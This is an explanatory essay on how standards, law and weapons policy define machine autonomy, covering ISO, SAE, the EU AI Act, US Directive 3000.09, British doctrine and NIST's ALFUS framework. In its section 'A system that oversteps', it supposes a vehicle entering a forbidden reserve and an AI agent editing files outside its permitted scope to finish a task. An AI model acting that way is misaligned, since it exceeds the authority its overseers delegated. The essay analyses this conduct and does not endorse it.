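Authority can also grow or shrink while the machine stays the same. Luck and colleagues compare this to how employers supervise new staff closely at first and trust them with more as they do well. They describe a proposal by Barber and Martin that ties an agent's autonomy to its share in making a decision. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that only takes commands has none, and one that shares the decision has less autonomy the more others take part. On the simplest reading, a vehicle that decides its route jointly with two officers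 has one third of the autonomy it would have alone, and giving it a better planner wouldn't change that figure.

It is harder to know when to adjust the share. Someone has to watch the agent's performance, and Luck and colleagues ask how often, and whether the agent should decide for itself when to seek help. Withdrawing permission is especially awkward underwater, where a radio order to stop may not arrive. An operator can get around this by giving permission that expires, such as "You may search until 18:00", which needs no further message as long as the vehicle's clock works.

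Giving a machine less authority doesn't always make it safer. Wheeler discusses the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her six seconds before impact and classed her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that it needed to brake hard, but it had no authority to make an emergency stop. Because false alarms might have made the car behave erratically, the engineers had left emergency braking to the safety driver, and a second is very little time for a person to take over.

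### A system that oversteps

Suppose the vehicle is back at B with 6 units of energy, a net blocks the direct leg to D, and its orders are to stay out of the reserve around C. Every remaining route to D passes through C. The vehicle can obey and return to A, which uses 2 units and abandons the mission, or it can disobey and go through C, reaching D with 2 units left.

The vehicle's choice depends on how its engineers wrote the limit. If they removed C from the set of places it may enter, the planner finds no route to D and the vehicle goes home. If they wrote the limit as a penalty, say 10 extra units in the planner's calculation for entering C, the planner still picks the route through C because no other route reaches D. Even a penalty of 1,000 would not change that, unless the planner may also give up on reaching D. The vehicle could also surface and request permission. If that uses 1 unit,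 and each hour of waiting uses another, it can wait an hour and still have the 4 units it needs to go through C.

Suppose it goes through C without asking. It has composed and selected a course of action using accurate knowledge of the map, its battery and the net, so it meets the Board's sentence on capability. But it doesn't fit the sentence on delegation, because it has acted outside the boundaries of what anyone delegated.

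It seems better to say that the vehicle kept its autonomous capability when it entered the reserve, and used it without authority, than to say that it stopped being autonomous. An employee who exceeds her spending limit is likewise still making decisions. Saying that the vehicle stopped being autonomous follows the Board's wording closely, but people would then have to stop calling a machine autonomous just when they most wanted to complain about its autonomy. If the vehicle instead kept its capability, one of the Board's two sentences describes what the system can do, and the other describes the arrangement under which it ought to do it.

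The vehicle also has not acquired goals of its own. It crossed the reserve to reach D, where the navy wanted it to go. A vehicle needs only weak autonomy to overstep its limits, though one following a fixed script would have stopped at the net. A better planner can make overstepping more likely by finding routes that a worse one would have missed.

The same problem can arise with an AI agent. A company might test an agent that is allowed to edit only one team's code and find that it sometimes changes other teams' files to finish a job. This wouldn't be evidence that the agent is too weak to form plans, and a buyer who looked only at the capability sentence would have no reason to reject it. It also wouldn't show that the agent has goals of its own, since it exceeded its scope while working on the task it was given.

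A test may also miss the problem. If an agent exceeds its authority in one task out of 1,000, a team that tests it on 200 tasks has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then gives it a million tasks a day, the agent will exceed its authority about 1,000 times a day.

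## Autonomy as independence from operators in standards, law and weapons policy

If an AI agent exceeds its permissions and does damage, lawyers may have to decide whether it acted autonomously, and they will look for a definition in a contract, a standard or a statute. Under most official definitions, autonomy depends on whether a person intervenes. One international standard and one former British military doctrine require so much more that it is doubtful any existing machine qualifies.

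### Two ISO definitions, eight months apart

The usual reference for robot makers is ISO 8373, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), published by ISO, a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A machine can meet this definition without forming a plan or having more than one way of doing the job.

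A thermostat has autonomy in this sense, since it senses the temperature and cools the room without help. It isn't a robot, though, because ISO requires a robot to be a programmed mechanism that travels, handles things or positions them. An automatic door might count as a robot.

ISO uses autonomy to separate robots from what it calls robotic devices, such as a remotely operated arm. But it defines autonomy as an ability, so a robot still counts as one when a person takes control. ISO notes that a mobile robot can also have a remote control. A surveillance aircraft that can fly itself would still be a robot while its crew flew it by hand.

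In a note, ISO adds that people can evaluate the degree of autonomy by the quality of a machine's decisions and by its independence from humans. These two criteria can rank robots differently. Suppose one hospital delivery robot chooses a good route 95% of the time but calls for help ten times a shift, while another chooses a good route 60% of the time and never calls. ISO gives no general formula for deciding which has more autonomy, and leaves the evaluation to depend on the application. It also lists planning algorithms among the technologies that raise a robot's degree of autonomy, but it doesn't require planning, whereas the Defense Science Board's 2016 definition does.

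A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the definition word for word. It also defines an "autonomous mode", in which a robot accomplishes its mission without direct human intervention. Its example is a service robot waiting for a command, so a robot can be in autonomous mode while standing still.

Eight months after the 2021 vocabulary, ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, published a vocabulary for AI with a very different definition. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines a system as autonomous if it can change its own goal, or the domain it was meant for, "without external intervention, control or oversight". The underwater vehicle that composes its own route to D isn't autonomous under this definition if it can't replace D with a goal of its own.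 The definition is close to the strong autonomy that some philosophers and computer scientists require.

In the ISO/IEC AI vocabulary, a system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. ISO 8373, the robot vocabulary, defines autonomy in nearly the same way. A factory robot that runs overnight unattended is therefore autonomous in the robot vocabulary but only automated in the AI vocabulary.

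ISO/IEC 22989 places the ability that the Defense Science Board required under "planning" rather than autonomy. Planning is computation that composes a workflow from actions to reach a specified goal. The standard defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, and AI systems in general work toward human-defined objectives. Under these definitions, software can be an AI system, an agent and an excellent planner without being autonomous.

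Few products, if any, seem to meet the one-sentence definition of autonomy from ISO and the IEC. A customer-service program that starts giving legal advice has, in a loose sense, changed its domain of use without supervision. ISO and the IEC presumably didn't mean to count that malfunction as autonomy, but their definition doesn't exclude it.

### Why the driving standard avoids the word

SAE International, a professional body for engineers, lists "autonomous" among the terms it advises against in *J3016_202104* (2021), the document that defines its levels of driving automation.

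SAE gives three main reasons for avoiding the word "autonomous". First, robotics and AI researchers had long used it for systems with the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, which resembles the Board's pairing of capability and delegation. Others then broadened it to cover everything such a system does, until it meant little more than "automated". Second, the word obscures whether a car depends on outside help. If a car needs data from roadside equipment or a control centre for an important function, SAE would call it cooperative. Third, lawyers use autonomy to mean self-government, and even the most advanced car follows algorithms and its user's commands.

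Usage of "autonomous" had also become inconsistent. Some people reserved the term for Level 5, others applied it to every level, and some state laws applied it to roughly Level 3 and above.

SAE's own levels depend on who does which part of the driving:

| Level | The system | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | steers and controls speed | watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | does all the driving under set conditions | takes over when asked |
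| 4 | does all the driving under set conditions and brings the car to safety if something fails | need not respond |
| 5 | does the same wherever a typical driver could drive | need not respond |

SAE numbers its levels from 0 to 5 but denies that they form a ranking. A higher level doesn't imply more sophisticated software. SAE points out that Level 4 vehicles have carried passengers around airports for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers. A Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A full description of a system must therefore include both its level and the conditions under which it works.

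These levels describe independence, but a car's behaviour is not enough to determine its level. SAE says that no complete set of tests could establish a system's level, so the manufacturer assigns it according to what the system is designed to do. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it and occasionally grabs the wheel. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still officially counts as the person ready to take over. Counting interventions instead would make the prototype look less independent than its level implies, and the car with the sleeping driver more independent.

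ISO also publishes this taxonomy, as ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). ISO has therefore published one document that defines autonomy as independence, another that defines it as the ability to change one's goals or domain, and a third that advises against using the word.

By contrast, the British Standards Institution's preview of its vocabulary for new kinds of aircraft (BSI, 2024) defines autonomy as a characteristic represented by a scale of human oversight and control. This treats autonomy almost purely as independence, because it doesn't mention anything the aircraft can do.

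### The EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory text, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention.

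The EU AI Act requires very little independence. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explained that a system has some independence if a person supplies the input and the system generates the output by itself. Only systems designed to run entirely under manual human control are excluded on this ground, so a program that answers one question and then waits for the next qualifies.

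The thermostat probably has enough autonomy for the Act as well. It isn't an AI system under the Act because it doesn't meet the separate requirement that a system "infers", and Recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules people have defined. The Act thus treats autonomy as independence and uses a different part of the definition to specify what the machine must be able to do. A court could find that a program ran all night without supervision and still conclude that the Act didn't apply to it.

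Europe has also adopted the stricter definition. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2023) made ISO/IEC 22989 a European standard in June 2023, and the members of the European standards bodies must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. A product can therefore have some autonomy under EU law and none under the European standard.

EU machinery law has its own definition, which covers machines such as driverless tractors. According to *Autonomous systems*, from bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital change, "autonomous mobile machinery" has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". The institute objects that a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of those functions failed. A tractor with a broken obstacle sensor would no longer count as autonomous even if it kept driving itself, though it would be more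 natural to call it unsafe. Lawyers could avoid this result by judging the mode as the manufacturer designed it, as SAE does with cars, but the label would then be less informative about how a tractor performs in use.

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European government that wants to regulate autonomous weapons has to find a definition elsewhere.

### The American directive

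The most influential definition for weapons comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

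The distinction depends on who selects the target. If a soldier points a homing missile at a particular tank and fires, the missile may steer itself for several kilometres, but it is semi-autonomous because the soldier chose the tank. If she instead launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead, to circle over a valley for two hours and dive onto any enemy radar it detects, the munition is autonomous. She has chosen a place, a time and a type of target, but not the particular radar it hits. The munition might do this with quite simple electronics. The Department of Defense expressly applies the directive to guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

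Autonomy in functions other than target selection doesn't affect whether a weapon is classed as autonomous. A drone can take off, navigate and land by itself and still be a semi-autonomous weapon if an officer picks every target. The directive also covers functions on crewed armed platforms, so a warship with a crew of 200 can carry an autonomous gun.

Weapons classed as autonomous get extra scrutiny under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the directive makes senior officials responsible for overseeing such weapons and sets up a working group to support their reviews. Congress has since added duties, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a provision that covers notification of waivers under the directive and also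 involves legal reviews. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. A commander might do that by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on.

The definition has hardly changed since the Pentagon introduced it. In November 2012 it referred to intervention by "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, and in January 2023 the Pentagon dropped the word "human". The change is minor, because the operator in the 2023 text is still a person. Garamone (2023) wrote in an official news item, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the policy was unchanged. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) agreed that the revision wasn't radical but criticized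 this, because it considered the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 may bring a bigger change. It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense with concerns about a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgment. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing definitions. The deadline fell on 3 September, so anyone drafting a contract or a law should check the latest text before relying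 on the 2023 wording.

Officials often describe the policy in terms that don't fit its definition. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This can be true only if the person who switches the weapon on counts as being in the loop for everything it does afterwards, because a weapon that waits for a human to approve each attack isn't autonomous under the directive.

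US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under the directive, such a system is an autonomous weapon if the AI selects a target and initiates the attack, even if a person is monitoring it. An official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". American warships have long carried guns that can do both, so the statement is true only if those guns don't count as AI.

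### The British test

British doctrine of 2017, in JDP 0-30.2, defined an autonomous system by its capabilities. The system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to use that understanding, along with its perception of its surroundings, to take appropriate action to bring about a desired state. It also had to be able to choose a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight and control, though these might still be present.

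The last condition resembles the Defense Science Board's requirement to select among courses of action, but the demand for understanding goes well beyond that requirement. The underwater vehicle receives a destination, which is an instruction rather than an intention. If the navy wanted the vehicle at D to look for mines before a ferry arrived, and the ferry changed course, a sailor who knew the purpose would know that D no longer mattered, but the vehicle would carry on to D.

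A British doctrine note from 2011 expected autonomous systems to be, in effect, self-aware and to match a human's understanding of the situation. The 2017 version dropped self-awareness but still required "understanding", which engineers have no agreed way to test. If a drone told to protect a convoy moves to watch a bridge ahead of it, observers could disagree about whether it understood the order or was following a behavior its designers had planned for that situation.

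### One gun, two verdicts

The US Navy and the Royal Navy use Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. If its radar detects a sea-skimming missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds before impact. In automatic mode, the gun's computer checks whether the object's speed and course match the criteria for a threat. If they do, it aims, fires and checks whether the object is still flying. The crew can stop it but doesn't have to approve the shot.

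Under the American directive, this gun is an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and engages a target without further intervention. More precisely, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, since the crew can override it. The directive does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden attack, so the Pentagon can call such guns autonomous without having to justify each one.

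Under the British doctrine the same gun is automated. It applies criteria that engineers wrote in advance, so someone who knew them could predict what it would do, and it does not understand why the ship is to be protected. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target, though the aircrew survived. A gunner who understood the purpose of the exercise would have known not to shoot at the aircraft.

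The verdicts change with the way people use the gun, and an imaginary drone can reverse them:

| Weapon | American directive | British doctrine of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | autonomous, with operator supervision | automated |
| Phalanx when the crew must order each shot | semi-autonomous | automated |
| A drone that turns "protect the convoy" into its own plan but needs approval for each shot | semi-autonomous | probably autonomous |

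Some of these entries depend on how one reads the definitions. The American definition is based on what a weapon "can" do once activated, and a Phalanx waiting for an order could fire by itself if somebody turned a switch. The table classifies the gun by the mode in use. If it were classified by its design, it would be autonomous in both modes. The British verdict on the drone is only probable because one could argue that the drone depends on human control to fire. But the doctrine was about whether a system depends on people to decide what to do, and this drone doesn't.

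The Defense Science Board's sentence on capability would lead to the same answers as the British doctrine in all three cases, but for reasons that are easier to establish. Phalanx doesn't compose courses of action, so there is no need to ask whether it understands.

### The complaint in the House of Lords

British ministers repeatedly said that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Critics replied that this promise was easy to keep because the official definition was so demanding that no existing system met it. Under that definition, the navy could fit guns that fired without approval, and the government could buy munitions that chose their own targets, without either counting as autonomous.

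A House of Lords committee on AI took up the complaint in 2018. It found the British definition clearly different from those of most other governments and thought that this limited the country's part in international talks. It recommended that experts agree within eight months on new wording close to what the rest of the world used, but the government didn't change the definition.

A second Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, its report on AI in weapon systems, in December 2023. By then, Britain had gone from a very demanding definition to none. The committee was surprised that the government had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon system. It recommended adopting one and thought the definition could be written to outlast changes in technology. For its own work, the committee used wording close to the American directive's.

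The Ministry of Defence had told the committee that a narrow definition could soon become outdated in a fast-moving field and could hinder international discussions. The government again declined to adopt one in its February 2024 reply, preferring to rely on international humanitarian law and on its policy of keeping meaningful human involvement, suited to the context, throughout a weapon's life.

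The worry that a definition will become outdated is reasonable for the 2017 doctrine, which tied autonomy to an ability that researchers were only beginning to build. It is less persuasive for the American wording, which had barely changed over eleven years of rapid progress in AI. The government's position also leaves a practical gap. An official deciding whether a new munition needs special review can't start by asking whether it has meaningful human involvement, because the review is supposed to determine that.

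### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts works from a draft that its chair revises between sessions. The 2024 and 2025 versions describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, or both, and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Like the Pentagon's definition, this one depends on the absence of human intervention and leaves out planning, learning and understanding.

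The draft calls this a characterization because states disagree about whether they need a definition at all. In 2018 China proposed a far narrower description, covering only weapons that operate entirely without human intervention, can't be stopped once started, and can learn from their surroundings in ways that go beyond human expectations. This combined a demanding test of capability with a demanding test of independence. Phalanx would fail both, because its crew can stop it and it doesn't learn. A ban on such weapons would have required few states, if any, to give anything up.

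The expert group's mandate was to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument and to report to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026. The group can only make recommendations, so its 2026 meetings could not give any wording legal force. The conference also works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states voted in December 2024 for further consultations on these weapons and three voted against, but such resolutions are not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums use no agreed definition.

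Without a shared definition, people can use the same words and mean different things. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes in early 2026 that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions". Directive 3000.09 doesn't define a "fully" autonomous weapon. A contract that used the phrase without explaining it would leave unclear whether the limit applied to a weapon like Phalanx with a crew watching.

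### The case for counting interventions

Definitions based on independence from operators have lasted in law and policy partly because outsiders can check whether a system meets them. An inspector can examine the controls, orders and firing log to see whether a crew approved each shot. To apply the British test, she would have to establish whether the weapon understood its orders, and its owner would be unlikely to show her the software.

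This advantage is limited because a log records only what happened on the days it covers. The official definitions mostly concern what a machine *can* do without a person, or what its makers intended, and SAE concluded that no set of tests could settle that for a car. A state could also demonstrate a weapon in a mode that requires approval, then remove that requirement with a software update.

Independence definitions also direct attention to the people who answer for an attack. If a soldier chose a tank as the target and the missile hit an ambulance, she is an obvious person to question. But if a munition circling a valley selected the ambulance itself, investigators have to ask who chose the valley, who wrote the target criteria and who judged that no ambulances would pass. Knowing that nobody picked that particular target helps them more than knowing that the munition was good at planning,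 though it doesn't establish who was at fault.

A third advantage is that these definitions ignore how a machine works. Two munitions that seek out radars pose much the same problem for commanders, even if one compares signals with a list and the other uses a neural network. Legislators who defined autonomy by a technique would have to rewrite the law whenever engineers found a new technique. The loitering munition and Phalanx both use fairly old technology, and many people would want a law on autonomous weapons to cover at least one of them.

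### Mines, thermostats and the moment of activation

The standard objection to a definition that leaves out a machine's design is that it covers machines hardly anyone would call autonomous, such as thermostats and simple land mines.

A mine reacts to pressure much as Phalanx reacts to radar signals, and the difference between a pressure threshold and a set of speed and course criteria seems to be one of complexity. If reacting to pressure doesn't count as selecting a target, then what Phalanx does doesn't seem to count either. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which defines autonomous weapons by the lack of human intervention, accepts that mines are a rudimentary kind. The Pentagon avoided the question by stating that Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to mines.

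An overly broad definition of autonomy does little harm when the consequences are mild, as when a thermostat counts as autonomous under ISO 8373. It matters much more in a ban, because a treaty against every weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention would prohibit a ship's defences against missiles that arrive in 20 seconds. Many states have therefore favoured banning weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law and restricting the rest.

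A deeper objection is that "without further intervention" doesn't specify how recent the last intervention must be. A captain may switch Phalanx to automatic for ten minutes while watching the radar. A soldier may bury a mine that kills a civilian eleven years later. Both weapons act without intervention after activation, but the captain can predict far better what his weapon will hit. Drafters in Geneva have tried to address this with limits on where and how long a weapon may operate, which would distinguish the two cases better than any finer definition of autonomy.

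The definition can also miss systems that people would want it to catch. CSIS argues that the US definition should cover the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Suppose software proposes 40 targets an hour and one officer has 90 seconds to approve or reject each. A separate unit then fires missiles at the approved targets. Counting interventions correctly classifies every missile as semi-autonomous, because an operator selected its target. But it is misleading about the system as a whole, because the software decided which 40 out of perhaps thousands of objects the officer would consider, and after a few hours he may be approving nearly everything.

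A definition that covers too much is easier to repair than one that covers nothing, because drafters can list exceptions, as the Pentagon did for mines and shipboard defences, and argue about each one in public. If Britain had signed a treaty against autonomous weapons in 2017 using the definition in its own doctrine, it could have kept every weapon it owned.

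## Why capability and independence vary separately

Two machines' logs can record the same number of operator interventions for different reasons. One operator may have taken over because her machine was stuck, while another may have been under orders to approve every move of a machine that could have managed alone. An engineer would have to fix the first machine, but a commander could let the second act without approval by giving a single order.

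Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, traced this confusion to two everyday meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when the French word *autonome* describes someone who can live independently. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in a country's autonomous region. Neither guarantees the other. A man may be able to cook, shop and pay his bills even though a court has put a guardian in charge of his affairs. An autonomous region may pass its own laws while depending on the capital for money.

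Self-sufficiency is relative to a task, so it isn't quite the capability that the 2016 definition requires. A machine can be self-sufficient because it is very able or because its job is very easy. Bradshaw and colleagues credit a thermostat with an admirable degree of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness within its limited job, at least until it goes out of calibration. They note, though, that a household model would not work outdoors in Antarctica.

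Goal-setting is also hard to classify. Luck and his co-authors hold that autonomous agents generate their own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues place this view under self-sufficiency because it describes the machine in absolute terms, not in relation to others. But a machine could generate its own goals and be very bad at reaching them. Such a machine seems better described as free from outside control, so the two terms may not cover everything people mean by autonomy.

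### The four combinations

If self-sufficiency and self-directedness can each be low or high, there are four combinations, and Bradshaw and colleagues associate a different problem with each:

| | Low self-directedness | High self-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-sufficiency | burden on the operator | over-trust |
| High self-sufficiency | under-reliance | people don't understand the machine well |

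In remote operation, the machine can usually do little alone and is not allowed to try, so a person has to do most of the work. Designers add capabilities largely to reduce this burden.

Under-reliance occurs when a machine is competent to act but human practice or policy prevents it. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, whose ability to act autonomously NASA didn't fully use because a failure would have cost so much. Instead, a large team of engineers micromanaged them.

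NASA's "under-reliance" may have been the right choice, because whether a machine is self-sufficient enough depends on the consequences of failure as well as on its skill. Suppose that letting a rover drive itself would save $1 million in engineers' time but add a 1% chance of losing a $400 million rover. The expected loss would be $4 million, so keeping the engineers would make sense even though the rover would almost certainly drive well.

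Over-trust occurs when people let a machine operate freely in a situation beyond its capabilities. This can happen without anyone giving the machine more freedom. When weed caught the underwater vehicle's propeller, for example, D was out of reach but still permitted. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore describe the balance between self-sufficiency and self-directedness as dynamic.

In the last combination, the machine is capable and people let it work, but they may not be able to tell what it is doing. David Woods, a co-author, calls this "strong silent automation". Suppose the underwater vehicle waits at B for two hours while a dredger works above C. Waiting may be an excellent plan, but if the vehicle doesn't report the plan, the crew may assume it has broken down and send a boat to fetch it.

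Bradshaw and colleagues think designers should raise self-sufficiency and self-directedness together while making the machine easier to understand. An army that only bought planning software, or only withdrew its operators, would raise one without the other.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Bradshaw and five other colleagues had drawn the distinction in 2004, in *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. One dimension covers the actions an agent is capable of in a given context, and the other covers those it is permitted or obliged to perform.

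The two sets of actions may overlap only partly, as they do for the underwater vehicle at B, where the net is ahead of it and the reserve around C is off limits.

| Action | Can the vehicle do it? | May the vehicle do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Return to A | yes | yes |
| Go to D through C | yes | no |
| Go straight to D | no | yes |
| Cut the net | no | no |

Only the return to A is both possible and permitted. If an engineer fitted a blade for cutting nets, the vehicle would have no more choice until its orders also changed. The operator could give it more choice by lifting the ban on C, which would take one message and no engineering.

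Obligations narrow the choice further. If the vehicle is also ordered to return to A by 18:00, it may have to leave B at once, even though waiting there is possible and otherwise permitted.

Goodrich and colleagues take the 2004 account to imply that an autonomous robot must be able to perform some set of tasks and must start, stop and modify them itself. This comes close to the Defense Science Board's pairing of capability with delegation, but neither account gives a way to measure how much of each quality a machine has.

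### NIST's three axes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a working group in 2003 to measure the autonomy of unmanned systems. People from more than 20 government organizations spoke at its first workshop, and the group had held 17 by the end of 2007. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents an initial version of the results.

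The group wanted more than a count of human interventions because of machines like the washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but doesn't strike people as highly autonomous. It therefore scored a system on three axes:

| Axis | Some of the metrics |
|---|---|
| Mission complexity | levels of subtask in the mission, number of decisions, need to collaborate, amount of replanning |
| Environmental complexity | proportion of moves that would work, speed of change, ease of recognizing objects |
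| Human independence | share of mission time in which people intervene, share of the plan that people prepare, operator's workload |

The human independence axis also accounts for how detailed the operator's orders are. An operator who assigns only a mission gives the machine more independence than one who specifies the route, and much more than one who controls the individual motors.

The group originally called the environmental axis "environmental difficulty", then decided that the name was too subjective. One of its proposed metrics is a ratio:

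$$\text{solution ratio} = \frac{\text{number of choices open to the machine}}{\text{number of those choices that meet the objective}}$$

In the middle of a flat field, every move is acceptable and the ratio is 1. At B, the underwater vehicle can head for A, C or D. With no net and no ban, it can reach D directly or through C, so two of the three choices work and the ratio is 1.5. If the net blocks the direct leg, only C works and the ratio rises to 3. If something closes C as well, no choice works and the ratio is infinite.

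The ratio doesn't measure how hard it is to carry out a correct choice. A robot facing one bridge has one correct choice whether the bridge is ten metres wide or barely wider than its wheels. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest adding a grade of difficulty, such as "highly restrictive" for a bridge only 5% wider than the robot.

Even then, the score would depend on the vehicle as well as the environment. If the underwater vehicle had 3 units of energy left instead of 6, it could no longer go through C, so the ratio would change even though the sea had not. Huang and colleagues recognize that the same terrain can differ in complexity from one vehicle to another. A large ground vehicle crosses a ditch more easily than a small one, but the small one can use a narrower bridge.

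### An ability with a level that measures something else

Huang and colleagues define autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve its assigned goals. This is a capability definition, and a broader one than the Defense Science Board's. The working group hadn't settled whether to add learning and the ability to build a model of the world.

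The terminology volume of NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) equates the level of autonomy with only one of its three axes, human independence. It calls the measure that uses all three axes "contextual autonomous capability". At the first workshop, "level of autonomy" had referred to all three, and the group later narrowed the term.

A new planner that halves travel time would give a vehicle more autonomy under NIST's definition, but the vehicle's autonomy level need not change if its operator is as busy as before. The renaming also undermines the washing machine example, because if the level measures only human independence, a machine that needs nobody during its task should rank near the top of the scale.

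Participants in the workshops often asked whether an ant has the same autonomy level as an unmanned vehicle when both are fully autonomous. Huang and colleagues answer that the two might have the same level, but in totally different contexts. This answer is reasonable as long as people quote the mission and the environment along with the level. A level quoted alone, as in an advertisement, would make the ant look as advanced as the vehicle.

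Human independence combines what a system can do with what people allow it to do. Huang and colleagues expect a system to become more independent as it gets better at sensing, planning and acting, but several of their metrics measure who does the work. When NASA's engineers planned a rover's movements, the human share of the planning was high, and it would have been just as high if the rover had been unable to plan. The definition of contextual autonomous capability also depends on someone's judgement, because it refers to the human independence that "can be allowed".

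### How the scores combine

To score a mission, an evaluator breaks it into subtasks, scores each one on the metrics, multiplies the scores by weights that reflect their importance, and averages the results from the bottom up. In the example that Huang and colleagues work through, a subtask of moving to a position scores 6 on one metric with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2:

$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 8 \times 1.2}{2} = 7.8$$

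This divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With the printed method, a subtask with a perfect 10 on both metrics would score 11, which is above the top of the scale. Huang and colleagues left open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and suggested using only weights of 0 and 1 until the group had written guidelines.

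An average can also hide a serious weakness. A vehicle that scores 10 for tactical behaviour but 2 for perception averages 6, even though it would be carrying out sophisticated manoeuvres based on a poor picture of its surroundings. Huang and colleagues recommend using the lower score when one ability limits the other.

The choice becomes harder when an evaluator wants one number for all three axes. Huang and colleagues give three combinations that each add up to 15:

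| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 |

A farmer who wants grass cut might prefer the machine in the middle row, which does simple missions with little help. A warehouse owner might prefer the one in the bottom row, which does complex missions in easy surroundings. Adding the scores assumes that a point gained on one axis always makes up for a point lost on another. The working group generally thought that a single number was an oversimplification.

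An experimental table in an appendix gives each axis a coarse score, from 0 to 3 for most machines, and adds the three together. A system operated entirely by remote control could handle very complex missions in very complex surroundings and get 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, the same total as a system that scored 2 on every axis.

Perhaps a remotely controlled system shouldn't get full credit for a mission when its operator does all the thinking. The working group hadn't agreed on this. Some participants thought a mission is equally demanding whoever performs it, while others thought its complexity could depend on how much of the work people do, because people and machines break a job into different tasks.

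### Successful paths and possible paths

Goodrich and colleagues measure fulfilment without scoring scales, as $|SP|/|BP|$, the share of a machine's possible paths that reach the goal in time. To calculate this share, an analyst has to specify the possible states of the environment, which states count as the goal, how one state leads to another, and the time limit $\tau$.

The thermostat's perfect score of 1 depends on these choices. Suppose its target is 20°C and the room can start anywhere from −30°C to 30°C, the range Goodrich and colleagues use. If the air conditioner cools the room by half a degree a minute, the temperature can fall 10 degrees in the 20 minutes allowed, just enough to reach the target from the hottest start.

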